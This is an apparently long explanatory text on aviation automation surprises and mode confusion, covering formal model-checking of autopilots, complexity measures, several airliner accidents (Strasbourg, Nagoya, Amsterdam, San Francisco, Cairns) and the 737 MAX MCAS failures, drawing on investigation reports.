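The case in the last row happened to an airline crew in 1989. They were climbing to 27,000 ft and had just passed 26,500 ft when controllers told them to descend to 24,000 ft. The autopilot had already entered capture mode when the first officer selected the new altitude. The aircraft went on climbing at about 300 ft a minute, with no altitude warning, and neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude. By then they were at 28,500 ft, 4,500 ft above their assigned altitude. At that rate, climbing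 the last 2,000 ft would have taken more than six minutes.

According to Degani and Heymann, pilots were practically unaware of the condition, and neither the manual nor ground school covered it. Teaching it would not have been enough, because the display never showed the height at which the capture began. A pilot would have had to notice the mode change as it happened, read the altimeter at that moment and remember the number. Rushby concluded that no user model based on the displayed information could track this autopilot accurately.

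He suggested a light beside the altitude window that would come on if the aircraft was going to capture the selected altitude. A more radical alternative was to change the logic so that selecting a new altitude during a capture would put the autopilot in the mode that always flies to the selected altitude. The 1989 crew proposed that the computer should not let the aircraft climb above the last assigned altitude when the pilot selects a lower one. Rushby thought this would prevent the overshoot but would still leave pilots without a simple and accurate model.

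A light is more likely to work here than on the MD-88, because it would respond to the pilot's own input and the pilot would have a reason to check it straight afterwards. In the 1989 case, there were several minutes to do so. The light would also have to show what the aircraft was going to do, since Degani and Heymann noted that a pilot given only the starting height would still have to work that out.

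### Measuring complexity

Comparing models in this way shows whether a particular user model fails, but not how hard the machine is to understand. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, tried to measure that difficulty with cyclomatic complexity, a tool that programmers use to judge how tangled a piece of code is. It counts the linearly independent paths through a diagram of the program's decisions. For a connected diagram with *e* arrows, *n* points, one start and one end, the complexity is

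*v* = *e* − *n* + 2

A mode change that depends on a single yes-or-no condition has two paths, so *v* = 2. If it depends on two conditions that must both hold, *v* = 3. Vakil and Hansman count *v* = 2 for the change from following the programmed route to flying a selected heading, and *v* = 5 for the change from "flight level change" to altitude hold.

They also ran a web survey asking airline pilots which mode transitions they found difficult, and compared 29 of these with about as many typical ones. The difficult transitions had high cyclomatic complexity. Many pilots, flying several types of aircraft, named the transitions involved in changing to a new altitude and levelling off there. Both autopilots described above went wrong during this manoeuvre, which suggests that they were not isolated bad designs.

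The survey links complexity to the difficulty pilots report, not to how often they make mistakes. A low complexity score also doesn't make a design safe. Rushby's model of the MD-88 autopilot had only four pitch modes and one on-off setting, and it still produced the surprise. A transition with complicated internal logic, on the other hand, can be easy to use if a simple rule predicts the result. To account for this, Rushby suggested measuring the size of the smallest user model that predicts the machine correctly.

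Vakil and Hansman traced the complexity to how autopilots had developed. They followed the systems from the Boeing 727 of 1964 to the 777 of 1995 and concluded that step-by-step additions appeared to have left no consistent overall model. They considered training and better feedback as remedies, but also proposed that designers write the operator's model first and derive the software specification and the training from it.

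### Assumptions and missing numbers

The method needs a finite list of modes, which an autopilot has but an AI agent may not. It also needs simplified quantities. To model the 1989 incident, Rushby reduced altitude to eleven levels and let the aircraft move one level at a time. This can produce false alarms, because the model may allow sequences that are physically impossible. But if a loose model that includes all the real sequences never breaks the requirement, a stricter one won't either.

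The results depend on how accurately the models describe the machine and the user. Rushby said he had no idea whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, since he wanted only to explain the technique. The additional surprises he found are therefore properties of his specifications, and an engineer would have to check whether they occur in the aircraft. Analysts base the user model on training material or on what seems plausible, and real pilots may believe something else. Rushby argued that a plausible model was enough because he was looking for designs likely to cause errors. That is reasonable when the search finds a problem, but when it finds none, pilots with a different model may still be surprised.

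Campos and Harrison (2001) observed that both the Leveson and Palmer analysis and Rushby's were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. Rushby knew from Palmer's report what had gone wrong before he wrote his models, so finding the same problem again was a weak test. Finding the flaw in the proposed repair is better evidence for the method, because two experts had examined that design by hand and had not reported the flaw.

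These models also leave out attention, recall and the time it takes to move a hand to a wheel. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that includes time, which could represent a case like the captain's tenth of a second more realistically.

Finally, the search shows that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will happen. Its output doesn't distinguish a sequence that occurs on every tenth flight from one that occurs once in the life of a fleet. Bolton, Zheng and Kang added the probability of human error to formal analysis in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*. Those probabilities have to come from data about people, since the rules of a state machine don't include how often anyone misreads a display.

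## Airliner accidents in which crews misread the automation

Accident investigators use flight recorders, wreckage and the accounts of any surviving pilots to work out what went wrong. The four accidents in the table all happened on the approach to landing, and in each one the crew seem to have expected the automation to do something it was not doing. The casualty figures come from the official investigations, except those for Nagoya, which come from the Aviation Safety Network's database of air accidents.

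| Accident | Aircraft | Deaths | What the crew apparently expected | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148, Strasbourg, January 1992 | Airbus A320 | 87 of 96 aboard | A descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees | Descended at 3,300 ft a minute |
| China Airlines 140, Nagoya, April 1994 | Airbus A300-600R | 264 of 271 | Pushing the control wheel would bring the aircraft down to its approach path | Adjusted the tail to raise the nose |
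| Turkish Airlines 1951, Amsterdam, February 2009 | Boeing 737-800 | 9 of 135 | The autothrottle would hold the selected speed | Kept the engines at idle, as for touchdown |
| Asiana 214, San Francisco, July 2013 | Boeing 777-200ER | 3 of 307 | The autothrottle would stop the speed falling too low | Left the thrust where the pilot had set it, at idle |

### Strasbourg, 1992: one knob for two kinds of descent

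A320 pilots could set the autopilot's descent in two ways. In vertical speed mode (VS) they chose a rate in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode (FPA) they chose a slope in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and showed the number in the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". A button in the middle of the panel switched between the two modes.

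The two settings have very different effects. If *g* is the aircraft's speed over the ground and *θ* the angle of descent, the vertical speed *v* is

*v* = *g* × tan *θ*

An aircraft flying at 137 knots down a 3.3-degree slope descends about 800 ft a minute, which is roughly the rate the Air Inter crew needed. To descend at 3,300 ft a minute on the same slope, they would have had to fly at 565 knots.

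The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a flight in darkness and cloud. The captain had planned to use the instrument landing system for the opposite end of the runway, but the controller warned him that he might have to wait for three departures. The captain switched to an approach that relied on a radio beacon and briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The controller then gave him headings to fly to the start of the approach. Air Inter's procedures called for selecting flight path angle (FPA) mode before the turn towards the approach. The commission of inquiry concluded that the autopilot had almost certainly stayed in vertical speed (VS) mode, perhaps because the panel paired VS with heading mode, which made the controller's instructions easier to follow.

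The aircraft began its descent in about the right place. It descended at 3,300 ft a minute, and just under a minute later it hit a wooded mountainside at about 2,600 ft.

Several displays showed evidence of the problem. The FMA showed the active mode and put a white box round the label for ten seconds after it changed. But a pilot can read that label only by looking almost straight at it, and both pilots were concentrating on the turn, which was too tight. The co-pilot was supposed to call out mode changes, but he called out none of the six in this part of the flight.

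The main display also repeated the heading, speed and altitude that the pilots had selected, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. The needle showing the actual vertical speed could not go past 2,000 ft a minute. Beyond that, the pilots had to read a two-digit number giving the rate in hundreds of feet a minute, so the display would have shown "33", the same digits as in the captain's briefing. The number should have been amber for about the last 40 seconds. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that show which way to steer, stayed centred because the aircraft was following the selected descent. Twenty-eight seconds before the impact, the captain noticed that the aircraft was too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without looking for the cause.

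Nobody knows why he set that rate. The commission thought it "quite probable" that he believed FPA was active, either because he had forgotten to change modes or because he had pressed the wrong button. An identical button beside the knob switched the altitude display to metres. The commission thought it equally probable that he knew VS was active and mechanically dialled the number from his briefing. It considered a fault in the panel possible but not very probable. Only a mistaken belief that FPA was active would be mode confusion. Dialling the number from memory would be a slip, which a clearer mode label might not prevent.

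The commission could not show that the panel's design had caused the accident, but it thought pilots were likely to confuse "33" with "3.3", especially if they were new to the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. According to the commission, they failed to notice the descent mainly because they had largely stopped monitoring the vertical path.

Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. In a simulation, the first useful alarm came about 18 seconds before impact. Pilots took 5 to 6 seconds on average to react to such alarms, and the aircraft needed another 5 to 7 seconds to stop descending, so the crew would have had at least 5 seconds to spare. Even so, the commission would not say that the alarm would have saved this flight. Charts used by the Air France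 group carried a warning about false alarms on this approach, and the commission thought that a crew used to ignoring them would probably have ignored the real one too.

### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against the autopilot

The China Airlines crew knew about the mode that led to their accident. The co-pilot was flying by hand, descending through about 1,000 ft, when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. This lever is used to abandon a landing, and it selects a mode that adds thrust and guides the aircraft into a climb. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, treats this error as the start of the accident sequence. The aircraft rose above its approach path. According to the Failure Knowledge Database, the captain cautioned the co-pilot three times, but the co-pilot did not cancel the mode.

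The crew then engaged the autopilots while go-around mode was still active. On the captain's instructions, the co-pilot kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend back to the path.

Two surfaces on the A300's tail control its pitch. The wheel moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can also tilt the whole tailplane, or horizontal stabiliser, which has a more powerful effect. As the co-pilot pushed for nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser towards nose up. The two partly cancelled each other out, so the aircraft could continue its approach while the imbalance grew. The autopilot at Nagoya was compensating for the co-pilot's input, whereas the one in the fuel leak that Norman described was silently compensating for a heavy wing.

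The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the stabiliser had moved to its nose-up limit and that the crew continued the approach unaware of the abnormal situation. As the angle between the wings and the oncoming air increased, a protective function called Alpha Floor added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail first.

The co-pilot had triggered the lever about 5.5 km from the runway. At 140 knots, a normal approach speed, an airliner covers that distance in about 76 seconds. The accident aircraft slowed before it stalled, so the whole sequence probably lasted between one and two minutes.

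The crew knew which mode they were in but misunderstood its behaviour, which is one form of mode confusion. The captain's warnings show that he had noticed the go-around mode, yet he and the co-pilot acted as if the co-pilot could override it by pushing on the control wheel. A brighter "go-around" label would have given them no new information. They needed to know that the stabiliser was moving against them, or to have an autopilot they could override with the wheel.

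FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reported that investigators criticised the design of the flight-control computer system as well as the pilots' errors and the airline's training. The accident was one of those that prompted the FAA's 1996 report on crews and automated cockpits.

The same mechanism later occurred in a much smaller aircraft. In September 2015, a pilot on a solo training flight from Point Cook, near Melbourne, died when her aircraft hit rising ground. The Register's *Don’t fight automation software for control, just turn it off. FAST* (2018) quotes the Australian investigators' finding that she had probably moved the controls while the autopilot was on, and that the autopilot had trimmed against her until the aircraft descended rapidly. Neither the aircraft's handbook nor the avionics manual contained a warning about this. The investigators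 sensibly advised pilots to disconnect automation that isn't performing as expected, but this helps only if the pilot suspects that the automation is responsible.

### Amsterdam, 2009: an autothrottle that was landing early

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The Turkish Airlines 737 had two, and on its approach to Amsterdam the left one indicated −8 ft while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 ft up. The autothrottle was using that reading, and the false height activated its "retard flare" mode, which normally brings the engines to idle just before touchdown. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) gave this as the reason the thrust came down.

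The right autopilot took its height from the right altimeter and went on following the radio beam down to the runway. With the engines at idle, it could stay on the beam only by raising the nose. The lift *L* on a wing is

*L* = ½ × *ρ* × *V*² × *S* × *C*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C* a coefficient that increases as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, up to the point where it stalls. To keep the lift constant, *C* has to grow as 1/*V*². A 10% loss of speed requires 23% more from the angle, and a 20% loss requires 56% more. The autopilot was therefore using up the margin before a stall at an increasing rate, while the aircraft stayed on the correct path.

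Times in AeroSafety World (2010) show why the crew did not see the problem sooner. The autothrottle went into retard flare between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23, at about 175 knots. The speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected at 10:25:23. The stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall by shaking the control column, came on at 10:25:47, at 460 ft. The mismatch had lasted about a minute and a half, but until the last 24 seconds the aircraft was still faster than the crew wanted, and an autothrottle working normally would also have kept the thrust low.

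Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, so it had to lose height and speed together. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this obscured the change to retard flare and increased the crew's workload.

Dekker, a human factors specialist who wrote a report for the Dutch Safety Board, found that no autothrottle indication in the cockpit was unique to retard flare. The FMA shows "RETARD" both in that mode and when the autothrottle closes the throttles for an ordinary descent. The crew also got no warning that the altimeter had failed. They had noticed problems with it earlier in the descent, but to foresee the consequence, they would have had to know that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was in use.

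The Dutch investigators attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances", the Flight Safety Foundation reported, including the faulty altimeter, air traffic control's handling of the flight and the crew's failure to follow procedures. The approach was not stable at 1,000 ft because the aircraft had not settled at the right speed and configuration, so the crew should have gone around. When the stick shaker came on, they did not carry out the recovery procedure properly.

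In *Case Study*, Albright, a pilot, complained that the investigators had blamed Boeing's design and treated the crew as bystanders. Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could put the autothrottle into this mode in flight, but reasoned that the cockpit had enough other warnings to alert a crew. Dekker, by contrast, stressed how little the cockpit revealed about the mode. The two arguments partly concern different periods. For the first minute or so, neither the speed nor the thrust would have revealed the change, and the best clue was an ambiguous label. For the last 24 seconds, the airspeed indicator showed the problem, and a crew watching it would not have needed to know anything about modes. A single faulty sensor also triggered each of the two 737 MAX accidents, though through a different function.

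### San Francisco, 2013: an autothrottle on hold

The Asiana 777 was too high when it was 5 nautical miles from the runway. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change". In this mode, the aircraft flies to the altitude selected on the panel, which the crew had set to 3,000 ft in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 ft, so it began to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

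That movement of the levers changed the autothrottle mode to HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) that none of the three pilots watching the approach had noticed the change. The speed fell with the engines at idle, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. All this happened in the last 5 nautical miles, which take a little over two minutes at 140 knots, so the change could not have gone unnoticed for much longer than that.

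HOLD was a deliberate feature. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explained that pilots of older aircraft had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors disengage from the levers, and the thrust stays wherever the pilot sets it. This gives pilots more control, but the change to HOLD was indirect, because a pilot who moves the levers to correct an unwanted climb may not realise that he has also given up automatic speed control.

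The FMA showed HOLD throughout. AIN's *Asiana 214* suggests that the monitoring pilot probably missed the earlier change to flight level change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further. According to AIN, the crew could have corrected the problem by accident when the pilot flying called for the flight directors to be turned off, as the airline's procedures required on a visual approach. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed. The procedure let the monitoring pilot turn his back on, but only after both had been off. The aircraft's speed protection therefore depended on a switch that had no obvious connection with thrust.

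The airline put much of the blame on this design. In a statement quoted in GBH's *NTSB* (2014), it argued that the crew had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even after HOLD. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late go-around. But the NTSB also listed the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors, and said they had made a mode error more likely.

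The crew did not need to understand HOLD to see their airspeed, which supports the NTSB's emphasis on monitoring. But three pilots missed the same label, which suggests a fault in the display or the training, although their errors were not independent because they were working on the same problem on one flight deck.

### Displayed, noticed and understood

An automatic change can be called "silent" even when the system signals it. At San Francisco, the system signalled the change but nobody noticed. At Nagoya, the captain noticed the mode, but the crew did not understand how it would respond to pressure on the control wheel. At Amsterdam, the label did not distinguish a landing mode from a normal descent. At Strasbourg, the display showed both the mode and the rate, and investigators could not establish whether the captain misread the mode or the number.

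A rule that systems must display their current mode would therefore have made little difference. The Strasbourg and San Francisco aircraft already displayed theirs, and the Nagoya crew already had the information. Labels showing what the automation would do next, which Woods and Sarter wanted, might have been more useful, though only if someone looked at them. A pilot who had forgotten how HOLD works would understand "speed not controlled", and anyone would see that "landing thrust" was wrong at 1,900 ft.

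### A turn towards high ground at Cairns

Automation can also surprise pilots who have read the mode correctly. On the evening of 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 took off from Cairns for Brisbane with 94 people aboard. High ground partly surrounds the airport, and the departure required an early left turn onto a track of 030 degrees. According to ATSB's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026), the flight management system should have calculated the track's position from the point where the turn began, but it appeared to set the position too early. As designed, it did not recalculate during the turn.

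The first officer turned more tightly than the computer had predicted and ended up left of its track, so the flight director pointed right. When he engaged the autopilot, still in lateral navigation mode, the aircraft turned right in the dark, towards high ground, to reach the computer's track. The captain saw the turn and told him to go left. Twelve seconds after engaging the autopilot, the first officer changed to heading mode with 030 degrees selected, and the aircraft turned back.

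The problem was that the computer had put a target in the wrong place. The mode and its label were correct. The flight director had been showing the right turn before the first officer engaged the autopilot, but the pilots had no simple indication of why. They recovered quickly because the captain was already watching the path closely and the aircraft's movement was easy to see.

The crew had also not raised the landing gear after take-off, because the captain had called "pitch rate" instead of "positive rate", the prompt for raising it. The unexpected turn and some altimeter alerts kept their attention on navigation. They found the gear still down more than three minutes later, and the captain raised it at once without checking the speed. It finished retracting at 252 knots, 17 knots above the limit. The aircraft was undamaged. Alliance has since moved all its Embraer 190s to newer software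 that keeps updating the path during turns.

### What accident reports cannot settle

Investigators know how the flight ended, which makes it easier for them to pick out the one indication that mattered from the dozens that did not. The French commission that investigated the Strasbourg crash warned in its opening notice that its understanding of events might differ substantially from that of the people involved at the time. Shortly before the crash, when the aircraft had already been descending at 3,300 ft a minute for about 20 seconds, the captain said quietly, "We'll have to watch it doesn't descend". He did nothing about the descent, and the commission could not tell what he meant, although in hindsight he sounds as if he had seen the danger.

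The evidence is often weakest on what the pilots believed. The pilots died at Strasbourg, Nagoya and Amsterdam, so investigators had to infer their beliefs from recorded words and actions. The Asiana pilots survived and could explain themselves, but they knew the outcome by then, which may have affected their accounts. At Cairns both pilots were available, but later recording had overwritten the cockpit voice tape.

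Each accident also had several causes, and nobody can test whether it would have happened without one of them, so choosing which to call the cause is partly a matter of judgement. At Strasbourg the causes included the shared window, the late change of approach, a crew new to the aircraft, poor communication between them and the missing ground warning. A safety recommendation does not prove that the problem it addresses was a cause either. The French commission deliberately made some recommendations about matters that it had been unable to confirm or that had no direct connection with the accident, because it preferred to err on the side of safety.

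The most serious gap is that we don't know how many flights had the same thing happen without harm. Estimating how dangerous an unnoticed change is would require dividing the number of accidents that followed such changes by the total number of such changes, but accident reports cover only the accidents, though they sometimes mention harmless cases. According to Albright, the Turkish 737's autothrottle had gone into the same mode on two earlier flights. The Cairns aircraft had made two other departures with its track too far out, and both times the crews had simply followed the flight director.

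Some harmless or nearly harmless cases do get their own investigation. FlightGlobal reported that mode confusion led another Alliance Embraer 190 into a sharp descent close to terrain near Alice Springs in August 2023. ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) describes a third flight, in which the approach mode unexpectedly disarmed and the autoflight system fell back to basic modes. These cases came to light because something else also went wrong, so they can't represent all the others.

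From reported incidents, the French commission estimated that A320 crews made the Strasbourg type of error, and failed to notice it for some time, roughly once in 100,000 flying hours. Airlines had flown the A320 for 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies about 14 such errors. In that time, one crash may have resulted from the same type of error. The true number of errors could be several times higher, since crews do not report everything. In two of the incidents the commission examined, the crew discovered their mistake only when the ground proximity warning sounded.

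## Protective functions that acted without telling the crew

Automation can also surprise a crew by intervening to protect them. Designers sometimes add a function that acts without being asked, because they expect pilots to need it in certain conditions. When it acts, that is a departure, meaning any action or omission by a system that differs from what its operator instructed or had reason to expect. Disclosure means telling the operator about a departure, before or after it happens, in a form the operator is likely to notice and understand. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a China Airlines 747 and a Royal Navy helicopter, a function with a sensible purpose acted while the crew knew too little about what it was doing.

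### What MCAS was for and how it grew

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight control software on the 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in May 2017. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle, the engine housings add lift ahead of the centre of gravity, so the nose rises more readily than on the older models. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

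Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. MCAS would act only if the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were both high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found similar handling problems in slow flight, near a stall. The load is not high in slow flight, so Boeing dropped that condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because a tail surface exerts less force at low speed. If *V* is the speed and *δ* the tilt, the force *F* is roughly

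*F* = *k* × *V*² × *δ*

where *k* is a constant. At half the speed, the same force takes four times the tilt, and 2.5 degrees is about four times 0.6. The larger movement was therefore reasonable near a stall. But an aircraft climbing normally with a faulty sensor could now receive a correction meant for much slower flight.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. It stopped when a pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same stabiliser. If the angle of attack still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again. Each full movement took about nine seconds.

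After the change, only the angle-of-attack measurement could trigger MCAS, and it came from one sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), which investigated the MAX, pointed out that every MAX had two such sensors and said that relying on one contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for a military tanker, compared readings from two sensors.

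### Why pilots had not heard of it

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator time. MCAS, a new function that moved the tail by itself, could have put that at risk. Boeing asked the FAA in 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "a plan to downplay MCAS" and says that Boeing also rejected an indicator light for it. Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

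Boeing also had a technical argument for the omission. Pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", a fault in which the tail keeps moving without a command. They switch off the electric trim with two cutout switches and turn a wheel beside their seats by hand. Boeing argued that a pilot facing an MCAS fault would only need to recognise the unwanted movement and follow this procedure, without knowing which software caused it. Manuals can't describe every function on an aircraft, so the argument isn't absurd.

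The safety of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX depended on pilots recognising a fault quickly. A stabiliser that keeps running is easier to identify as faulty than one that stops whenever the pilot trims and starts again five seconds later, as it did under MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, but the House committee reported that in a test by one of Boeing's pilots, a ten-second response led to a "catastrophic" outcome. The committee also found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

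### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly installed left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker began warning of a stall as the aircraft took off. Alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the captain work out that he should use the cutout switches. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

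None of the pilots knew that MCAS existed. The captain afterwards logged that the speed trim system was running the wrong way. That older 737 function also moves the stabiliser during manual flight, so he had blamed the closest match among the systems he knew. He didn't mention that he had used the cutout switches. According to a summary of the Indonesian transport safety committee (KNKT)'s *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), nobody fixed the fault because the log entry was incomplete.

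The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610 and got the same alarms. They asked air traffic controllers for their altitude and speed because they could not trust their instruments. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose went down further each time. All 189 people aboard died when the aircraft hit the sea.

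The heavy control column and turning trim wheels were signs of what was happening, but the wheels also turn when the speed trim system is working normally. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors might have pointed to the source of the trouble. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

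The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that the Indonesian investigators listed the design errors and the lack of information on how to handle failures among several factors. Creedy's account of the same findings includes Lion Air's maintenance and pilot mistakes.

### Ethiopian 302, after the disclosure

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to use the cutout switches, but did not name MCAS. Boeing named and described the function in a message to airlines three days later. MCAS had been public knowledge for four months when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

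The left sensor failed shortly after take-off and indicated an angle of attack of about 75 degrees. The captain's control column started shaking. MCAS began to act once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The table is based on the flight recorder data. A lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose down harder.

| Time since MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser setting, in units |
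|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 s | A pilot trims briefly nose-up | 2.4 |
| 20 s | MCAS acts again | 0.4 |
| 28 s | The pilots trim nose-up | 2.3 |
| 35 s | The first officer calls for the cutout switches and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 1 min 46 s | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 3 min 11 s | Two short electric nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
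| 3 min 20 s | MCAS acts for about five seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer called for the right switches 35 seconds after the trouble began. Using them stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at half its original setting, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. Aerodynamic forces on the tail are about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250, which makes the hand wheel much harder to turn. Later electric inputs imply that the crew had switched the electric trim back on, which also reconnected MCAS. The aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

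Investigators agreed about the role of MCAS but disagreed about the crew's. Ethiopia's transport minister, quoted by Africanews (2022), said that MCAS had repeatedly pitched the nose down "to the point the pilot lost control". The Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. It also thought the airline had failed to prepare its crews. In December 2022 it criticised the Ethiopian investigation for paying too little attention to human performance, and in January the NTSB (2023) added concerns about several of the report's findings. French investigators published similar criticism. National interests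 may have influenced both sides, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and the NTSB represents the country that built the aircraft.

The crew could have reduced thrust and trimmed further before cutting off the electric power. The FAA's directive mentioned trimming first, but only in a note, as something that pilots "can" do. The pilots also had much else to deal with. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) examines how the failed sensor affected the autothrottle, the flight director, the speed and altitude displays and the feel of the controls, as well as MCAS. It also covers tests of how much force was needed to turn the trim wheel.

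### How much disclosure alone would have helped

On the MAX, MCAS accepted false data from one sensor and had enough authority to overpower the pilots, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the system. Designers could have prevented each of these problems separately. The three flights with a faulty sensor form a small and imperfect natural experiment on the effect of not telling pilots.

| Flight | Did pilots have access to information about MCAS? | Did the crew use the cutout switches? | Outcome |
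|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | No | Yes, with a third pilot's help | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | No | No | 189 killed |
| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | Yes | Yes, then apparently reversed | 157 killed |

Telling crews about MCAS was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, since the previous Lion Air crew survived without knowing about it and the Ethiopian crew died despite having been told. Disclosure probably still had some value. The Ethiopian crew reached the trim cutout switches in about half a minute, while the crew of Lion Air 610 fought the trim for several minutes and never used them. Knowing about MCAS would have given the Lion Air 610 crew a reason to connect the turning trim wheels with the stall warning, and they had time to act on it. A better defect report from the previous crew might also have kept the aircraft on the ground, and their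 captain could have written one if he had known which system was responsible.

The Ethiopian pilots, by contrast, correctly identified the stabiliser as the trouble but could not return it to a normal setting. Their only information came from documents they had received beforehand. Nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was active or how far it had moved the stabiliser. Such an indicator might have led them to trim fully before using the switches, though nobody can know that.

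Comparing the two sensors would have been a stronger remedy in both accidents, because MCAS would not have acted. Limiting its authority would have left the crews with a shaking control column and contradictory instruments, but they could have held the aircraft level. Boeing eventually did all of this. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every MAX, and the FAA required simulator training that covers MCAS. Because these changes were made together, it is impossible to tell from the aircraft's later record how much each one contributed.

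### China Airlines 006: an autopilot that reached its limit

An autopilot can conceal a danger even when its data is correct. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines 747 with 274 people aboard was flying at 41,000 ft about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. In light turbulence, the automatic system that managed its speed reduced thrust on all four engines and then increased it again. The outer right engine did not respond and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

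The aircraft tended to yaw and roll right because it had more thrust on the left than on the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. Instead, it turned the control wheel left to raise the right wing, but it could turn the wheel no more than 22.9 degrees. Recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how the autopilot reached that limit.

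| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

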